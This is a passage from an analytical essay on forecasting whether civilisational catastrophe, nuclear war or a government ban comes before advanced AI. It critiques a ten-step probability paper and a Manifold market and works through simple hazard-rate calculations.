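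The usual criticism of the paper is that multiplying ten uncertain numbers almost always gives a tiny result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this and mention the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by giving him a 50% chance of clearing each of six hurdles. Silver's mistake was to keep the later hurdles at 50% even though a candidate who had cleared five would probably clear the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

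The estimate for war doesn't seem consistent with the calculation's earlier assumption that chip production expands enormously. A world that had managed this would probably have large chip factories in many countries, so losing Taiwan's would do less damage than it would today. The calculation also allows for war delaying AI but not for war speeding it up, for example by making governments spend more on AI. And an estimate of whether the technology will be ready by 2043 may already allow for a few bad years, in which case the derailment steps count the same delays again.

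Even so, the catastrophes contribute little to the paper's headline conclusion. Without the three derailment steps, the result would rise only from 0.4% to 0.7%, because the five technical steps have a combined probability of about 1%.

The probabilities for those technical steps now look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance that AI would find a way to learn faster than humans, and a 16% chance that running it would become cheap enough. They also thought early AI was unlikely to speed up research dramatically, because steam engines, computers and other tools had never caused a sudden jump in growth. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures that Patel cites. The overall estimate of 0.4% now looks far too low, although the strict definition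 might still not be met by 2043 because cheap robots and deployment across the whole economy remain difficult.

Faster progress also shrinks the derailment figures. They depend on the assumption that AI, if it comes by 2043, will probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a war that delays it by five years doesn't derail it in the paper's sense, because it still arrives before 2043. There is also less time for a war to start. A 40% chance over twenty years is about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect AI within five or ten years to reduce the figures substantially.

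### What Manifold's 2% measures

On Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, the answer "Earth's present civilization crashes before powerful AGI" stood at 1.9% in a market with 593 traders. This looks like an estimate of the chance that catastrophe comes before AI.

But traders in Manifold's market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* bet on why things went well, assuming that they did. The probabilities of the different kinds of success add up to 100%. In the full version of the answer at 1.9%, a wiser and more competent civilisation rises after the crash, so the 1.9% is the share of good outcomes that come about in this way.

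Calculating the chance of a crash from that share also requires the chance of a good outcome and the fraction of crashes that lead to one. If a good outcome has a 50% chance, the chance of a crash followed by a good outcome is 0.95%. The chance of a crash is then 3.8% if one crash in four leads to a good outcome, and 19% if one in twenty does. If a good outcome has only a 10% chance, both results are a fifth as large. The price is therefore compatible with almost any view of how likely a crash is.

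The definition of success makes it harder still, because an "okay" outcome has to achieve at least 20% of the best future that humanity could have had. One trader argued that the answer must be wrong because waiting for a new civilisation to rise would waste too much of that potential. Another replied that this depends on how well the new civilisation could use what the old one left behind. A third trader had bought more of the answer than intended, and such accidents can account for a noticeable part of the price when an answer is little traded and stands at 2%.

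Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the list of answers, warns in the description that splitting success into 15 stories makes it seem more likely than it is. Splitting success into many requirements, as the ten-step paper does, has the opposite effect. The payout problem also applies to play money.

### If the race for AI makes war more likely

So far, the calculation has treated nuclear risk and AI progress as unrelated, but a country that is losing the race for AI might start a war over it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how Russia might see this. If an American company were close to building AI that could do most work, Russia could expect to lose its export markets, military strength and influence, and would have little time to prevent this. Attacking data centres or chip factories might then seem less dangerous than doing nothing.

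Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent could have the same effect. In October 2025, 34 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 30% chance on the question *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024). The question is about the years after AGI, but a government that expects to lose its deterrent then has a reason to act before AGI arrives, while its weapons still work. On a related question, forecasters gave an 8% chance of a third world war within five years of AGI.

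Taiwan's chip factories add another motive for war, because control of the island becomes more valuable as AI does. But an invasion would probably wreck the factories, or at least cut them off from the foreign materials, parts and software they need, so it's unclear whether they make China more or less likely to invade. A government that was losing the AI race might still see an invasion as a way to stop its rivals from winning.

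AI could also make an accidental war more or less likely. Software that helps officers interpret warning data might recognise a scientific rocket that humans would mistake for a missile. But it might make new kinds of error that nobody understands in time, or lead governments to expect decisions in seconds instead of minutes. Nobody has good data on which effect would be larger.

Other effects would reduce the risk. AI could help governments check that others are keeping to a treaty. A rival may also prefer stealing AI to going to war over it. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the methods for training an advanced system, and perhaps the system itself, and a country that can copy its rival's AI has much less reason to bomb it.

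The effect of AI progress on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of war looks modest in their own numbers, though they call it substantial. Without AI progress, they lean towards about 30% for an invasion of Taiwan and 10% for a global war. The chance of at least one is then between 30% and 37%, depending on how much the two overlap. Their final figure, which includes the effect of AI, is 40%, at most a third higher.

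A larger effect is possible. If rivalry doubled the experts' rate from 0.24% to 0.48% a year for the whole period before AI arrives, the chance of ten million nuclear deaths first, with an average wait of five years, would be

0.0048 ÷ (0.0048 + 0.2) = 2.3%

instead of 1.2%. That is still only half of the 4.6% for a calmer world that waits 20 years. For a five-year race to be as dangerous as a 20-year wait, the yearly risk would have to be four times as high. If the wait were exactly 20 years and the risk doubled only in the last three, when everyone could see that AI was close, the total would rise from 4.7% to 5.4%.

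The two rates can also move together, because a war over Taiwan would raise the nuclear risk and delay AI. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave an invasion before 2030 a 25% chance and said it would multiply their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. To keep the average nuclear rate at 0.24% a year, the rate must be about 0.55% with an invasion and 0.14% without one. Suppose that any invasion would happen soon and would lengthen the average wait for AI from five years to ten. The chance of a nuclear catastrophe before AI would be 5.2% with an invasion and 0.7% without one, or 1.8% on average. The simple formula gives 1.2%, which is a third too low in this example.

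### A ban as another way for AI never to arrive

Governments could also ban advanced AI, so the chance that nobody ever builds it is higher than the 0.06% to 0.09% chance of a permanent halt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation and war each a 30% chance of pushing AI past 2043. Manifold traders attributed 3% of good outcomes to worldwide coordination to prevent powerful AI until humanity has found another way forward, slightly more than they attributed to a crash.

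A permanent ban by governments is a third event that could come first. If its rate is *b* a year, the chance that it does is roughly *b*/(*b* + *a*). With an average wait of 20 years for AI, a rate of just 0.01% a year gives 0.2%, more than twice the chance of a permanent halt through catastrophe. Even 0.01% may be too high, because permanent bans are so hard to maintain, but a small disagreement about politics can easily change the estimate more than a large one about nuclear war.

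A temporary ban is much more likely, and it would leave more time for a catastrophe. If the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is 0.1%, lengthening the average wait for advanced AI from five years to 25 would raise the chance that such a catastrophe comes first from 0.5% to 2.4%. If the agreement behind the ban also eased the rivalry between nuclear powers and halved the yearly risk, the chance would be 1.2%.
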